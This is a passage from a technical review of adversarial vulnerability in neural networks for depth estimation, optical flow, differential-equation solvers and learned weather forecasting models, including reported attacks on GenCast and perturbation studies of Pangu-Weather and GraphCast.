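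Robustness may also depend on how much information a network has about the forward operator. Auras and colleagues describe one group of experiments in which every image had the same forward operator, and reconstructions under attack still closely matched the measurements. In another group, the operator varied or was unknown, as it often is when a moving camera blurs a photograph. In these experiments, small perturbations drastically changed the reconstructions, which no longer fitted the measurements. They suggest that knowledge of the operator may explain the different results, but the experiments were separate, so other differences between them could be responsible.

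### Depth and motion in photographs

Estimating depth from one photograph involves an ambiguity similar to that in linear inverse problems, although it is not a linear inverse problem itself. If every object in a scene were twice as large and twice as far from the camera, the photograph would look almost the same. A depth network has to resolve the ambiguity using what it has learned about familiar objects and scenes. If it has learned to rely on a faint cue, a small perturbation of that cue could change the estimated distance of the whole scene.

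Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. Classical methods usually assume that a moving point keeps its brightness, which gives

Iₓu + I_y v + I_t = 0,

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical motion, and Iₓ, I_y and I_t are the rates at which brightness changes across the image and over time. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so motion along an edge is undetermined, much like a pattern in the null space. The motion across the edge is |I_t| divided by the steepness of the edge. If brightness changes by 0.5 per pixel, an error of 0.01 in I_t changes the estimated motion by 0.02 pixels. In a nearly flat area, where brightness changes by 0.01 per pixel, the same error changes it by a full pixel.

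Classical methods reduce this error by assuming that neighbouring pixels move together, which can blur the boundary between two moving objects. The same ambiguity affects a network, but the equations do not determine how strongly the network responds to a perturbation. Finding out which kind of method is more stable would require attacking both.

### Weather forecasts and other differential equations

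When a network replaces a solver for a differential equation, the equation determines how stable an accurate network can be. The heat equation, for example, multiplies the temperature pattern sin(kx) by exp(−k²t) after time t. For k = 3 and t = 1, about 0.01% of the pattern remains, so an accurate network would almost erase a perturbation with this pattern. Recovering the initial temperatures from the final ones is an inverse problem, and an exact solution would multiply the same pattern by about 8,100. The atmosphere is chaotic, so an accurate weather forecast has to amplify some small changes in its input.

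Imgrund and colleagues used their attack to make GenCast forecast false extreme weather at 100 populated places in 2022. They changed the model's input two days before the target time. For each variable, they limited the standard deviation of the perturbation to 0.25% of that of the background error, the typical difference between a short-range forecast and the later estimate based on observations. At this limit, the forecast wind speed rose by an average of 30.7 metres per second, temperature by 24.6°C and rainfall by 221 mm over 12 hours. In a separate test, the attack moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

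Much of this effect may come from tiny changes adding up. The attack alters two input states, each with more than 5 million values. If every value changes by 0.25% of its typical error, the whole perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.0025 × √10,000,000, or about 8 typical errors. If the typical temperature error is 1°C, a false rise of 24.6°C at a single grid point then requires an ℓ2 amplification of only about 3, although that rise is almost 10,000 times as large as the change to a typical input value. A heat wave that covers many grid points requires more amplification.

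Imgrund and colleagues compare the attack to tampering with less than 0.1% of the measurements, roughly the contribution of one satellite. But in their experiments they changed the processed global grid directly. A real attacker would have to alter raw observations so that the desired perturbation survived data assimilation, the step that combines them with other observations and an earlier forecast.

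They also did not attack a conventional numerical model or run one from the perturbed states. If a numerical model had predicted the same storm, the perturbation would have contained a physically plausible precursor, as in Genzel and colleagues' test, where TV minimisation also reproduced the false ellipses. If not, the storm would probably have been an error specific to GenCast.

Other attacks point to a similar weakness in learned weather models. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) changed forecasts at chosen places, using wavelets to control how much the input changed at different scales in space and time. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) also found learned models highly vulnerable to altered initial conditions.

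Since the 1990s, meteorologists have looked for the fastest-growing perturbations of numerical weather models to estimate forecast uncertainty, not to attack the forecasts. A forecast responds almost linearly to small perturbations, so the fastest-growing one lies along the input direction with the largest singular value, like worst-case noise in a linear solver. Standard methods for finding it require an additional program that computes the numerical model's derivatives.

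*Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025) describes a method that avoids these derivatives. It runs the forecast from a slightly perturbed state, subtracts the unperturbed forecast, and uses the difference to build the next perturbation, at right angles to all the previous ones. After a limited number of runs, it combines the results into a small matrix and uses that to compute the fastest-growing directions. In Huawei's Pangu-Weather network, the method found large weather patterns that began to grow immediately. It also works for numerical models, so researchers could use it to compare both kinds of model under the same budget.

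Winkler and Denhard cite a comparison by Selz and Craig (2023) in which the numerical model ICON strongly amplified very small perturbations, while error growth in Pangu-Weather did not depend on the size of the initial errors. ICON was more sensitive to tiny disturbances, but this doesn't make it worse, because the real atmosphere may amplify them too. The comparison did not search for worst-case perturbations, so it doesn't contradict the attack on GenCast.

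Gradients through a weather model can also improve forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) adjusted the initial conditions of 732 past forecasts by GraphCast, another learned model, to bring each forecast closer to the weather that followed. The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%. When Pangu-Weather was given the adjusted initial conditions, the error fell by only 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days.

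So part of the adjustment corrected real errors in the initial conditions, but much of it apparently compensated for flaws in GraphCast. Their earlier study of a single heat wave had found similar improvements in both models, so results from one case can be misleading. The different results also make it more important to test a perturbation in a second model, whether it helps or harms the forecast.

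### Which properties go with vulnerability?

Missing or weakly recorded information is associated with vulnerability in MRI, deblurring and super-resolution, but it does not explain every harmful perturbation. Auras and colleagues expect attacks to exploit patterns that the forward operator records weakly, but leave the question for future research. Their experiment with 1D signals gives mixed support. For weakly smoothed Tikhonov regularisation, the attack changed the reconstruction by 66.7 in squared norm but changed the measurements predicted from that reconstruction by only 20.5, so much of the damage was in weakly recorded patterns. For the U-Net, the two changes were 22.3 and 21.4, which gives no sign that the damage was concentrated in those patterns.

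The earlier examples with 10,000 pixels showed that having many inputs helps an attacker most when the target is a single detail, and that a large output is not a weakness in itself. None of these studies varied the number of inputs or outputs while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much either matters in practice.

The evidence is also mixed on whether using known physics makes a method more robust. Applying the forward operator repeatedly seemed to help ItNet, but it was the main weakness of the multi-coil network that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The diffusion solver used the known operator at every step and still produced false brain structures.

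The strongest experimental evidence shows that training with noise (jittering) reduces vulnerability, but the controlled comparisons cover only reconstruction, deblurring and denoising. Choi et al. and Imgrund et al. attacked existing networks without retraining them, so we don't know how much jittering would help in super-resolution or weather forecasting. Too much jittering could also make a weather model suppress the growth of real disturbances that an accurate forecast needs.
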